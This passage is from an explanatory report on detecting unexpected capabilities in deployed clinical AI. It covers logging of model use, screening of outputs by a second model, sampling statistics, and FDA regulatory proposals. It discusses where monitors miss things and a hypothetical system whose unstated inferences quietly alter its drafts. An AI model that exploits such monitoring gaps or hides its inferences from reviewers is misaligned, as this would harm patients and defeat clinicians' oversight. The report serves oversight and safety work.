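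The team can also replace about a fifth of the test cases each year. It can then compare results on the remaining cases directly with earlier results, and use the new cases to check whether scores on the old ones are still believable. A separate sealed set would stay uncontaminated for longer if the team used it only to confirm important findings.

### A re-test schedule

No published study shows how often to repeat capability tests. The following schedule is a reasonable starting point for a hospital and manufacturer that share the testing.

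| When | What to run |
|---|---|
| Every night | Five short prompts to the foundation model, several times each; about 20 invented patients through the whole product |
| After a change to the model, prompts, filters, retrieval or tools | The full fixed list on both versions, with two-sided comparisons; single-input tests for any gain |
| Before connecting new data | The combinations that include the new source, and one run without it |
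| After a change to scanners or laboratory equipment | A sample of the fixed list on patients from before and after the change |
| Every year | The full fixed list with new prompts and probes; recent patients; an open-ended search |

The nightly test uses invented patients because it would otherwise send real records to the supplier 365 times a year. Running these cases through the whole product can detect a changed prompt or filter, which a test of the foundation model alone would miss. The alarm threshold has to be strict because, at the 5% significance level, the test would raise about 18 false alarms a year on an unchanged product, compared with about one every three years at 0.1%.

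The yearly test is worthwhile even if nothing appears to have changed, because researchers keep finding better ways to elicit capabilities. It should compare the product with the original baseline as well as with last year's version. If an update gains 24 of the 400 pairs and loses 16, McNemar's statistic is 1.6, and the team would reasonably dismiss the difference. After four such updates, the product might have gained 66 pairs and lost 34 since release. The statistic would then be about 10.2, even though no single update had produced a significant difference.

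## Finding unexpected capabilities in records of live use

Re-tests can only cover the inferences on the team's list and those found by an open-ended search. Clinicians ask for things that aren't on the list, and the system's answers sometimes include conclusions they didn't request. A hospital that records these exchanges can search them for capabilities its testers did not anticipate.

### What to record

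For each use of the hypothetical drafting system, the log should record the inputs the system received, the user's request, the system's answer, the software version and what the clinician did next. The list of inputs matters most for combined-input capabilities. If the laboratory feed fails for a day, the drafts may look normal, and only the log will show that the system wrote them without laboratory results. The log should preserve the inputs as received, because staff later correct notes and add results. It should also keep any text that a filter removed, since a blocked answer may contain an inference that no user saw.

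*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a common format for records of live use. MedLog is based on syslog, the standard that computers and network equipment use to report events. Each run of a model produces one record with nine fields.

| MedLog field | What it could hold for the drafting system |
|---|---|
| Header | Time, record number, links to related runs |
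| Model instance | Exact model version, any databases searched |
| User identity | The radiologist, or the software that started the run |
| Target identity | The patient |
| Inputs | The request, hidden prompts, X-ray, laboratory results and notes |
| Internal artifacts | Retrieved documents, confidence scores, blocked text |
| Outputs | The draft as the radiologist saw it |
| Outcomes | The signed report, later tests and diagnoses, death |
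| User feedback | Ratings and comments |

The software sends each record in parts. It sends the first five fields when the run starts, so even a failed run leaves a record. Later messages add the rest, so a hospital can add a patient's death to the record of a draft written eleven months earlier. For large files such as X-rays, the record can hold a pointer instead of a copy. Even so, Noori and colleagues expect a hospital to generate gigabytes to terabytes of records a day. They suggest keeping full detail during pilots and after major updates, and only samples at other times.

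They tested MedLog on four systems.

| Site | What the system does | Patients | Records | One finding from the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warns of organ failure in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 | Risk scores fell as laboratory results got older |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Judges tetanus severity from a wearable sensor | 15 | 3,406 | Alerts stayed frequent while patients recovered |
| San Diego | Answers questions for sepsis quality reports | 60 | 3,766 | Repeated answers differed more when notes needed interpretation |
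| New York | Predicts missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 | Patients missed 58.5% of evening appointments; the model predicted 31.7% |

The Bern result comes closest to an unexpected inference. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average risk score was 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was less than 2 hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Noori and colleagues conclude that the model partly uses recent testing as a sign that doctors are worried. Earlier researchers had suspected this and found only a minor effect in stored data, but their test excluded times when blood pressure or lactate measurements were missing. The live comparison is observational, so patients with old results may have differed in other ways. Running the model on the same patients' data with altered test times would settle whether the timing itself affects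 the score.

None of the four systems lets users ask whatever they like, and even the language model in San Diego answered only a fixed set of 17 questions. The pilots therefore show that hospitals can keep such logs and learn from them, but not that the logs would reveal a new use of a general system. Noori and colleagues call for demonstrations on generative systems. Adoption is also at an early stage. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification (0.0.1)* has a version number typical of a first draft, and there is little sign of routine use beyond the pilots. A hospital can still start on its own by installing software that sits between its systems and the model and copies each exchange into the log.

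The hospital also needs to mark text that AI wrote. Once a radiologist signs an AI draft, it becomes part of the notes that the system may read next time. If the system inferred in March that a patient drinks heavily, a reviewer in June could mistake that inference for something a doctor recorded. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) describes a guide from HL7, a health data standards body, for marking data that AI has influenced and recording which system and prompt produced it. If a prompt later turns out to be faulty, the hospital can find everything that came from it.

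### Signs of a new capability

The most direct sign of an unexpected capability is a request outside the intended use. If doctors start asking the drafting system how long patients are likely to live, they may have found its answers useful. They may also be trusting answers that are no better than chance, so a popular request justifies testing the system but doesn't show that it can do the task.

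An output may also state something that does not appear in the inputs. Suppose that, over a year, the system describes 40 patients as diabetic although their notes never mention diabetes and their laboratory results include no blood-sugar test. To check whether these statements are inventions, the hospital offers all 40 patients a blood test, and 18 turn out to have diabetes. If 12% of patients of the same age, sex and weight have undiagnosed diabetes, chance would produce about five cases. With 18 cases, the system is probably detecting diabetes from other information in the inputs, whereas with only five it would probably have been guessing. The team can rerun the saved cases, leaving out one input at a time, to find out where the information comes from.

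Doctors should test all 40 patients, or a random sample of them. If they tested only the patients who already looked diabetic, a high share would have diabetes even if the system could not detect it.

Clinicians' actions can show that they rely on the system for a new purpose. For example, radiologists might keep the system's unrequested remark about frailty in the signed report, or surgeons might open its drafts just before deciding whether to operate. The Bern team found that doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours after 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of comparison periods. Noori and colleagues note that the patient's decline may have caused both the alarm and the test, so a pattern like this in the logs does not by itself show that the system influenced anyone.

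Staff can also use a model's usual output for the wrong patients. The Digital Medicine Society reports a hypothetical example from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, in which a model that predicts kidney function in intensive-care patients is visible to staff who treat outpatients. If they used it, the request and the output would look normal, and only the patient's location would show that the use was new.

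A complaint may be the only sign that a system has inferred something patients consider private, for example when a letter mentions something a patient never told anyone. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* includes complaints and user behaviour in its account of AI monitoring, alongside drift and safety events. Hospitals usually send complaints to a patient relations office. That office needs a way to pass them to the testing team, with the date and patient number so the team can find the log entry.

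### Grouping requests

Suppose users at a busy hospital send the drafting system 20,000 requests a month, far too many for anyone to read. Software can turn each request into an embedding and group the requests whose embeddings lie close together. A reviewer then reads about ten requests from each group, writes a short description of the group and marks whether it falls within the intended use. The following month, the software assigns new requests to the existing groups and reports which groups have grown and which requests fit none of them.

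Many clustering programs discard requests that fit no group as noise. Reviewers should read a sample of these requests every month, because the first person to discover a new use may be the only one asking for it.

Grouping the requests separately for each set of inputs makes it easier to notice capabilities that depend on a combination of inputs. For example, questions about prognosis might make up 0.2% of requests that include only an X-ray and 3% of those that also include laboratory results. Users may have learned that the system answers these questions better with both, or they may ask them more often about sicker patients, who have more blood tests. Either way, the team knows to test the system's prognoses from X-rays and laboratory results together.

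Requests with similar wording can require different inferences. "Is she fit for surgery?" may be about a patient's lungs in one conversation and her chance of survival in another. Grouping short summaries of the whole exchange, as in the study of Copilot conversations, reduces this problem but relies on a model to summarize accurately. These methods appear to be largely untested on clinical requests.

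### Screening outputs with a second model

Grouping requests will miss any conclusion that nobody asked for, so someone has to check the outputs. Kellogg and colleagues recommend having a second language model screen outputs often and cheaply, and having people review the ones it flags.

A screening model works better if it extracts every conclusion about the patient from the medical AI's output, because one that looks for a fixed list of inferences will miss the unexpected ones. It then checks whether each conclusion appears in the text inputs and falls within the intended use, and flags any that fail either check. A screening model that reads only text cannot check a conclusion against the X-ray, so a radiologist has to review many of the flags.

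Kellogg and colleagues add that people must periodically "audit the auditor". Checking flagged outputs reveals false alarms, but finding misses requires checking unflagged outputs too. Suppose the screening model flags 400 of 20,000 outputs, and reviewers confirm that 80 of these contain an unexpected conclusion, so one flag in five is correct. The reviewers also read a random 600 of the 19,600 unflagged outputs and find three (0.5%) that the model should have flagged. This rate suggests about 98 misses in total, so the model caught roughly 80 of 178 cases, or 45%.

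This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only three misses. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.1% to 1.5%, so the screening model may have caught from 22% to 80% of the cases. Reviewers can narrow the range by reading more unflagged outputs each month and combining the results, as long as the screening model stays the same.

The team can also insert invented outputs with known unexpected conclusions and count how many the screening model flags. This is quick, but it only shows how well the model finds the kinds of conclusion the team thought to invent. Two people should independently label some of the real outputs, since reviewers may disagree about what counts as unexpected. The team has to repeat all these checks when the screening model changes.

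If the same company supplies both models, they may miss the same things. A screening model that also associates enlarged red blood cells with drinking might classify "likely alcohol use" as a fair summary of the blood tests and not flag it. A model from another supplier should help, though many models share much of their training text.

### Pooling sparse signals across tasks

Kellogg and colleagues argue that hospitals should combine warning signs from all tasks that rely on the same capability. They imagine a hospital that uses a language model to summarise hospital stays, document consultations and write discharge instructions. Reviewers occasionally find missing information in all three, but too rarely to show a pattern in any one task. After combining the reports, the hospital finds that the errors occur when the input exceeds a certain length, so it shortens long inputs for all three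 tasks.

Combining counts from several tasks can give stronger evidence of a change than the count from any one task. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 outputs from each of three tasks, expect four in each to have some unusual feature, and find eight. If the usual rate had not changed, a single task would produce eight or more about 5% of the time, so eight in one task is weak evidence. Across all three tasks, the reviewers expect 12 and find 24. A total that high would occur by chance only about 0.15% of the time.

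Pooling can also make a change in one task harder to detect. Suppose one task produces 12 unusual outputs and each of the other two produces the expected four. The probability of 12 or more by chance in the first task is about 0.1%. The probability of 20 or more by chance across all three tasks, where 12 are expected, is about 2%. The hospital should therefore examine the tasks separately as well as together, and set a stricter alarm threshold because it is running more tests.

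The example from Kellogg and colleagues is an illustration unsupported by data. It also concerns a failure, although they say the approach can also reveal emergent behaviours. Missing information looks much the same in any summary, whereas a new capability may look different from one document to the next. If a model can estimate a patient's chance of dying, it might mention frailty in a discharge summary, suggest a family meeting in the consultation notes and leave long-term advice out of the patient's instructions. Reviewers will be able to connect these signs only if they record the inference behind each one, which takes judgement.

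Pooling tasks by capability family can also make a capability that depends on combining inputs harder to detect, because the families are not based on which data each task receives. For example, if the capability depends on laboratory results and X-ray reports, consultation notes based only on a conversation will provide no evidence of it. Pooling tasks that receive the same combination of inputs, whatever their family, makes more sense.

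Hospitals can also pool signals. Kellogg and colleagues propose a shared monitoring scheme in which hospitals would keep their data but record their use of language models in a standard format such as MedLog. This would help most with capabilities so rare that one hospital sees a single case a year.

### How many outputs people need to review

If each output has probability *p* of showing some behaviour, and the outputs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* reviews is

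1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If reviewers read 300 random outputs and never see the behaviour, they can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 1%, because a rate of 1% would give this result only about 5% of the time. At the same confidence level, the upper limit after *n* reviews with no instance is about 3/*n*. A rate just under 1% would still mean almost 200 instances a month among 20,000 outputs.

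The same formula gives the number of reviews needed to see a behaviour at least once. A single instance is easy to dismiss as an accident, so the table also shows the number needed to see three.

| True rate | Reviews for a 95% chance of seeing one | Reviews for a 95% chance of seeing three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 630 |
| 1 in 500 | about 1,500 | about 3,150 |
| 1 in 2,000 | about 6,000 | about 12,600 |
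| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 63,000 |

At three minutes each, 6,000 reviews would take 300 hours. If reviewers recognise only half of the instances they read, they need twice as many reviews.

Outputs about the same patient are not independent, so these numbers can be too optimistic. In San Diego, the language model produced its 3,766 records from only 48 of the 60 patients. If reviewers had read every record without seeing a particular behaviour, the formula would put its rate below 0.08%. But if the behaviour depends on the patient, the reviewers have in effect examined only 48 cases, and it could still occur in about 6% of patients. Reviewing one output from each of 3,766 patients would be far more informative.

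Targeted sampling can greatly reduce the number of outputs a team needs to review. Suppose the drafting system produces 100,000 outputs in a few months, and 50 of them contain an unrequested prognosis. The team guesses that these prognoses are more likely when the system has all its inputs and the screening model has flagged the output. If 5,000 outputs meet both conditions and include 40 of the 50 instances, the rate in this group is 1 in 125. Reviewing about 370 random outputs from the group then gives a 95% chance of finding at least one instance, while sampling from all outputs would take about 6,000 reviews for the same chance.

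Targeting the 5,000 outputs reduces the number of reviews needed only if the team has guessed correctly that their rate is higher than the rest. If the rate in the group were only 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 reviews, more than the group contains. Noori and colleagues similarly warn that logs that record only high-risk events can leave out slow-growing problems in routine work. The Ho Chi Minh City system created a record only when its estimated probability exceeded 50%, so those records alone could not show how it behaved below that level.

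A hospital should therefore review both a targeted sample, to find out whether a behaviour exists, and a random sample of the remaining outputs, to limit how common it could be there. It should keep the results separate or weight them to account for how heavily it sampled each group. Suppose reviewers find three instances in 400 targeted outputs and none in 300 random outputs from the other 95,000. The targeted group then probably contains about 38 instances, but the others could still contain up to about 950.

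### What existing monitoring tools can detect

Existing tools mostly monitor how well a system performs a known task. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. They argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal statistical tests with error rates known in advance.

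Their main proposal is to compare a sample from before release with one from after it. One test asks whether the distribution of patient data has changed. Another asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount τ:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ  H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

where M₀ is performance before release and M₁ is performance after it. This test is one-sided, so it would not flag a gain. A third test compares the patients for whom the model was right or wrong at each time, and can detect a change in one group of patients even if average performance stays the same. The last two tests require a named task and correct answers.

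Hospitals could look for unexpected uses by adapting Dolin and colleagues' statistical test for changes in patient data. They would apply it to embeddings of requests or outputs. A significant difference between the embeddings from March and April, for example, would show that something had changed, but not what. Dolin and colleagues exclude language models from their framework, so this adaptation would go beyond what they propose.

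Sequential tests allow repeated checks as data arrive while limiting the overall chance of a false alarm. By comparison, a hospital that ran an ordinary test every week at the 5% level would have about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. One sequential test for a rare behaviour keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the usual rate is 0.1% and the team wants to detect a rise to 0.5%. Each output with the behaviour multiplies the score by 5 (0.5% ÷ 0.1%), and each output without it multiplies the score by about 0.996 (99.5% ÷ 99.9%). The team raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the rate has not risen and outputs are independent, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the team checks. Three instances in the first 400 outputs would give a score of about 25 and trigger the alarm.

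The Bern pilot used another kind of running score to monitor the difference in AUC between men and women. The score briefly reached 0.231, above its warning limit of 0.225, but Noori and colleagues think this was probably caused by the small number of patients in each 18-day period. A running score saves reviewers' time, but someone still has to name the behaviour and count the instances.

Researchers at Stanford checked an FDA-cleared product that detects bleeding in head CT scans by comparing its answers on 2,919 scans with those of five models they had trained for the same task (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*). The method needs only the product's answers, so a hospital can use it without access to the product's internal workings.

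| Agreement with the product | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement was therefore a useful warning. When the product reported bleeding and few of the five models agreed with it, Fang and colleagues calculated that correcting the flagged errors would raise accuracy by 4.7% to 38% in relative terms, depending on how common bleeding was. False alarms would affect fewer than 1% of cases. When the product reported no bleeding, the benefit outweighed the false alarms only where 30% of patients had a bleed.

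All five models agreed with the product on 138 of its 592 errors, or 23%. These scans mostly showed very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled it. Different models can make the same mistake, so a hospital that uses one model to screen another may miss some errors. The method also cannot find an unsuspected capability, since someone has to choose the task before training the five models. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) likewise describes uncertainty as only one dimension of oversight.

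Vanderbilt's monitoring system, VAMOS, has the broader purpose of overseeing AI across a health system. Salwei, Davis and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*, and their preprint, *Human-Centered Design of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Monitoring System* (2025), reports nine participatory design sessions. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* reports that the dashboard displays measures such as accuracy, fairness and drift, and that a network including UCSF and Mass General Brigham is developing around it. These measures describe how well a known model is working. For finding unexpected capabilities, the organisational side may be more useful, since a hospital with a central monitoring team has somewhere to send a strange output.

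*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested a similar platform in simulated use at two NHS sites. The platform tracked the inputs and outputs of radiology products and how often clinicians agreed with the outputs, while patient data stayed at each site. A rise in agreement could mean that a product has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it. The agreement rate would not show whether a product was making inferences outside its task.

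### Influences that leave no statement behind

All these searches examine the text of requests and outputs, but a capability can influence what a system writes without appearing in that text. Suppose the drafting system infers that a patient is close to death and therefore describes a small lung nodule in one brief sentence, without the follow-up scan it would normally recommend. The draft is grammatical, accurate and within the intended use. A reviewer might think the missing recommendation was an oversight or even good judgement, and the screening model would have nothing to flag because the draft doesn't state the inference about the patient's prognosis.

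The influence might appear across thousands of drafts. The team could select patients with similar nodules and compare how often the system recommended a scan for those who died within a year and those who did not. But someone would first have to suspect that the system responds to the risk of death. A difference could also reflect something legitimate, such as a note that the patient had declined further tests.

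The Bern model's reliance on recent laboratory tests was one such unstated influence. No alarm included the age of the results. The researchers found the effect because the model produced a number they could average, the data included the age of every laboratory result, and they had an idea what to look for. Free text is harder to average, and a hospital can't record every property of a patient that might matter. Logs are therefore most useful for studying unstated influences as a source of real cases for experiments, in which researchers change one input and compare the resulting drafts.

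### Patient privacy and unreported use

A log used to find unexpected inferences also stores them. If the system writes that a patient probably drinks heavily, the log keeps this statement even if the doctor deletes it from the report. Noori and colleagues recommend protecting MedLog records like other health records, with role-based access and pseudonyms in place of names. They also warn that a large set of detailed records could help an attacker find out whose data a model was trained on, or copy the model.

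The hospital can reduce the privacy risk by running the grouping and screening software on its own computers and showing reviewers only the cases they need. Reviewers don't need names to group requests, though free text may still identify someone with a rare disease. The hospital can delete detailed records after a few months if no one has flagged them, but it should keep a record that supports a finding long enough for the team to confirm it. After deleting records, the hospital can no longer search those outputs for a capability that it discovers later.

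Noori and colleagues also suggest including AI records when patients download their health data. Patients could then spot inferences that staff had missed, and some would complain. But a patient might learn from a download that a system had estimated their risk of death as high, so the hospital would have to decide beforehand how to handle such entries.

Logs also record what clinicians do. If managers use the logs to judge individual performance, staff may ask their more unusual questions on personal phones instead. Noori and colleagues recommend giving clinicians a strong voice in governing the logs, and acknowledge that MedLog would not capture chatbots that staff use on their own devices. They cite a survey in which 48% of clinicians across 109 countries said they used AI at work. That figure does not show how much of this use is outside approved systems. Even a small share could matter,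 because people who experiment privately may be the first to find new uses.

Besides rewarding staff who report private uses, hospitals can help them build those uses into the record system, as Kellogg and colleagues suggest. A doctor is more likely to report a clever prompt if doing so leads to an approved tool rather than a reprimand. Hospitals could also survey staff anonymously about the last three things they asked any AI tool to do, leaving out patient details. The testing team could add the surprising answers to its list of inferences to test, even when the hospital has no log of the original exchange.

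## What regulators require and what they are able to see

Most of the testing and log searching described so far is voluntary. American, European and British law all require manufacturers to collect some information about their devices after release, but these duties concern whether a device does its declared job safely and well. None directly requires anyone to find out what else the device can infer. A few come close, mainly by requiring manufacturers to notice how people use a device, which could reveal a capability once clinicians rely on it.

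In the United States, FDA can regulate only software functions that meet the legal definition of a device, according to the Congressional Research Service. A tool that transcribes clinical notes would probably fall outside FDA oversight, but if the same software produced diagnostic suggestions, FDA could regulate those functions (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). A transcription tool whose model could diagnose heart failure, but never does, would therefore stay unregulated. FDA slides list defining a generative product's intended use as a scientific challenge, because the product's inputs and outputs are open-ended.

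### Adverse-event reports and surveillance orders

A manufacturer must normally report to FDA within 30 days if it learns that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would likely do so if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

The FDA's reporting regulation, part 803 of Title 21, defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Intended performance refers to the use for which the company labels or markets the device. If the hypothetical drafting system correctly estimates a patient's risk of dying, it has not malfunctioned under this definition.

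An injury can be reportable without a malfunction. For example, the system might leave out a follow-up scan because of the inferred prognosis, and the patient's cancer might then go undetected. But someone would have to connect the injury with the system, and the draft would contain no sign of the inference. Harms to privacy alone are not reportable, because a serious injury must threaten life, cause permanent damage or need treatment to prevent such damage. A hospital would not have to report that its system had revealed a patient's drinking.

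Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets FDA order a manufacturer to study a device after release. One ground for an order is that the device carries moderate or high risk and its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The manufacturer has 30 days to propose a plan, and the study normally lasts up to three years. FDA chooses the question, so in principle it could ask whether a device makes a particular inference. But FDA would already have to suspect the inference and present the problem as a possible failure of the device. Section 522 is therefore better suited to following up a known concern than to finding an unknown capability.

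### Changes that trigger a new test

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that FDA's quality-system rules require new verification when a design changes after release, but a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change. A hospital can also change how a product is used without the manufacturer's knowledge. The hospital connected the drafting system to laboratory results and notes, so the manufacturer might not know that a test was needed.

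A predetermined change control plan covers changes the manufacturer expects to make itself. FDA's guidance asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes should keep the device within its intended use, so the tests normally cover the cleared task. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

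A manufacturer could include in its protocol a few inferences outside the intended use and commit to telling FDA if the system's score on any of them rose. This is probably the quickest way to bring capability tests into a US authorisation, because it uses an existing procedure. But the manufacturer would have to volunteer, and it has little reason to look for findings that could delay its updates.

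FDA can impose duties on every maker of a device type through "special controls", which it sets when it creates the type. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that an FDA official described one such control, which requires manufacturers to develop and carry out a plan for managing performance after release. FDA could write a similar control for software that drafts X-ray reports and include capability tests in it. FDA's general draft guidance on AI devices has less force. When FDA invited comments on the draft, due by April 2025, it said the recommendations covered a device's whole life but were not yet for implementation.

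### Where the 9% figure comes from

Dolin and colleagues' figure that only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a monitoring plan almost certainly comes from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024). The review examined FDA's public summaries of 692 AI devices and found that about 62 of the summaries (9.0%) contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance.

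The share of devices with some kind of monitoring plan is probably higher than 9%, because a plan need not include a prospective study and public summaries leave out much of what manufacturers send to FDA. But hospitals and patients usually see only the summary, and for about nine devices in ten, they could not tell from it whether a prospective study was planned. The review also counted studies of any kind, so its figure does not show whether any of the 62 examined anything beyond the cleared task.

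### The September 2025 request for comment

In September 2025, FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what data to use and which events should trigger a closer evaluation. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that FDA received more than 100 comments. Patients wanted stronger reporting after release, while medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting. Device companies asked FDA to use its existing rules instead of adding requirements.

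RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the industry groups considered the quality-system rules sufficient. CTA, a technology trade association, also told the FDA to try existing frameworks first but expected them to need "meaningful adaptation". It warned that rules built for physical devices could force generative products into fixed forms and slow safety updates. The American Hospital Association saw gaps in monitoring. According to 24x7, it argued that AI tools, especially generative ones, adapt by design and that some risks may emerge only after deployment.

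In January 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the device lobby AdvaMed thought FDA already had the powers it needed, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its regulatory pathways. The industry's position is reasonable for a known task, because manufacturers must already investigate complaints and correct faults under their quality systems. It is weaker for an unsuspected capability, which may never produce a complaint or look like a fault.

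### FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, FDA set out its most detailed ideas on generative products in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not draft or final guidance, and it does not change policy or set expectations for future submissions. FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

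FDA would assess risk on two scales, how independently a function acts and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output could be. Among FDA's examples, as reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on adjusting insulin is also only information, but it ranks high because a mistake could do serious harm. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive. FDA would also judge a long conversation as a whole, since it might begin with general information and end by telling a patient what to do.

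The grid applies only to functions that someone has identified. A manufacturer could place "draft a chest X-ray report for a radiologist to check" on it, but not "estimate the risk of death within a year", because nobody has declared that function. If someone did, the estimate might rank low on the first scale, like the cardiovascular risk score that FDA uses as an example of non-directive information. It could rank much higher on the second, because a surgeon might refuse to operate because of it.

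Covington notes that FDA has not explained how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid fits with the three existing device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It warns that a small difference in a product's position on the grid could lead to very different burdens, and that manufacturers would then design products to fit the boundaries rather than to address the risks.

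### The ten benchmark elements

Before a product's release, FDA would benchmark it with large sets of reusable tests, then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. FDA modelled this on how doctors qualify, since examiners do not test a doctor on every case either. Innolitics lists the ten elements of the benchmarking, and FDA would choose among them based on the product's intended use and risk.

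| Element | Examples of what testers would check |
|---|---|
| S.1 Recognising emergencies | Sending patients to urgent care too late or too readily |
| S.2 Staying within scope | Manipulative prompts; long conversations that wander; refusing too often |
| S.3 Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated facts |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions |
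| E.2 Gathering and analysing information | Missed diagnoses, stopping too early |
| E.3 Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, implausible values |
| E.4 Communication | Plain wording, pressure on the patient |
| R.1 Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, inputs in a different order |
| R.2 Performance across groups | Demographics, accents, literacy |
| A.1 Acting through tools | Recognising tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps |

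Scope maintenance, S.2, comes closest to a test for capabilities outside the intended use. A tester might ask the drafting system how long a patient is likely to live, then repeat the question in more persuasive ways. The system would pass if it declined and fail if it answered, whether the model could predict survival accurately or only guess. The result therefore does not show what the model can infer outside its intended use. The test also cannot detect an inference that changes the wording of drafts that are otherwise within scope.

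The other elements have similar limits. R.2 would not reveal whether a product can tell which group a patient belongs to. None of the ten elements, as Innolitics describes them, compares single data types with combinations. A regulator could add this comparison without many new procedures, because R.1 already involves running the same cases repeatedly with altered inputs.

FDA would test "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", which avoids much of the error that comes from testing the foundation model alone. The test would still not cover anything a particular hospital connects to the device later.

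According to FDA's summary, the tests before release would establish whether a device "performs as intended". The second stage might also reveal unexpected behavior. One of five possible methods is shadow deployment, in which the product runs on live cases while staff record its outputs and keep them out of patients' care. The outputs would come from real combinations of data, and reviewers could search them for conclusions outside the intended use before any clinician saw one. FDA would have to ask for that search, since a study of accuracy would not include it.

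The Chamber wants testing to focus on defined tasks under intended-use conditions, and it objects to broad claims of "competency". Its argument has some merit, because a high general score might lead buyers to trust a product with tasks it does badly. But a stricter focus on intended use would also remove some of the few tests likely to reveal other capabilities.

Lenz objects that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. Manufacturers normally derive pass marks from a statement of what the product must do, and FDA has not explained how to write such a statement for a product whose outputs vary. Capability tests have the same problem because no requirement covers an inference that nobody wanted, so the manufacturer would have to decide what level of ability counts as a finding.

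### Monitoring under the FDA proposal

One of the three approaches FDA describes for monitoring after release is periodic re-benchmarking against the thresholds set before release. According to Innolitics, a modified product would be "re-benchmarked against the same capabilities". This would miss any capability that nobody had listed.

In the second approach, independent clinicians would review a sample of real inputs and outputs. This has the best chance of revealing something unexpected, because the reviewers would see what users asked for and which data the system received. But reviewers told only to mark drafts as right or wrong could pass an accurate prognosis that nobody requested, and a small sample could easily miss a rare behaviour.

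The third approach is to monitor for drift, but for the reasons given at the start, this does not detect new capabilities. FDA also asks, in question 20, whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do part of the monitoring, though somebody would still have to check what such agents miss.

### Supplier changes and master files

In Question 24, FDA asks how a manufacturer should detect and evaluate changes that the supplier makes to a foundation model. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. Inexpensive repeated tests can also detect many of these changes. FDA has not decided what a manufacturer should do after it detects one. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from recording the change in the manufacturer's quality system to obtaining FDA's authorisation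 before using the new version.

If the manufacturer only files a record of a change, FDA may not learn of the change, or of any new capability it brings, until an inspection. Advance authorisation would give FDA the results earlier, but when the change comes from a supplier, the manufacturer could seek authorisation in advance only if the supplier kept the old version running while FDA decided.

A model's supplier could give FDA some information about the model itself, in confidence, through a voluntary master file. Device manufacturers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. Innolitics reports that the file could include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups, safeguards, commitments to announce updates, and whether audit logs are available. The file would not authorise the model for any medical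 use, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the manufacturer would still have to prove its own device safe and effective.

The idea responds to a problem that an FDA advisory committee discussed in November 2024. According to FDA's summary of the meeting, the committee wanted evidence such as error rates, repeatability and stress tests, but noted that manufacturers might struggle to provide it when another company owned the model. It suggested that manufacturers supply what information they could about the training data.

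A master file could record that a model's embeddings encode race or allow patients to be matched between scans, but the file would be confidential, so a hospital might still not learn this. It would also describe the model before a manufacturer adds prompts and a hospital adds data, so it could not show which inferences the finished product makes from several inputs together. Suppliers also might not take part. FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks in question 25 what would make the files useful. Innolitics thinks a file could help a supplier attract medical customers, which is plausible if the file leads FDA to review those customers' products faster.

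### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after it

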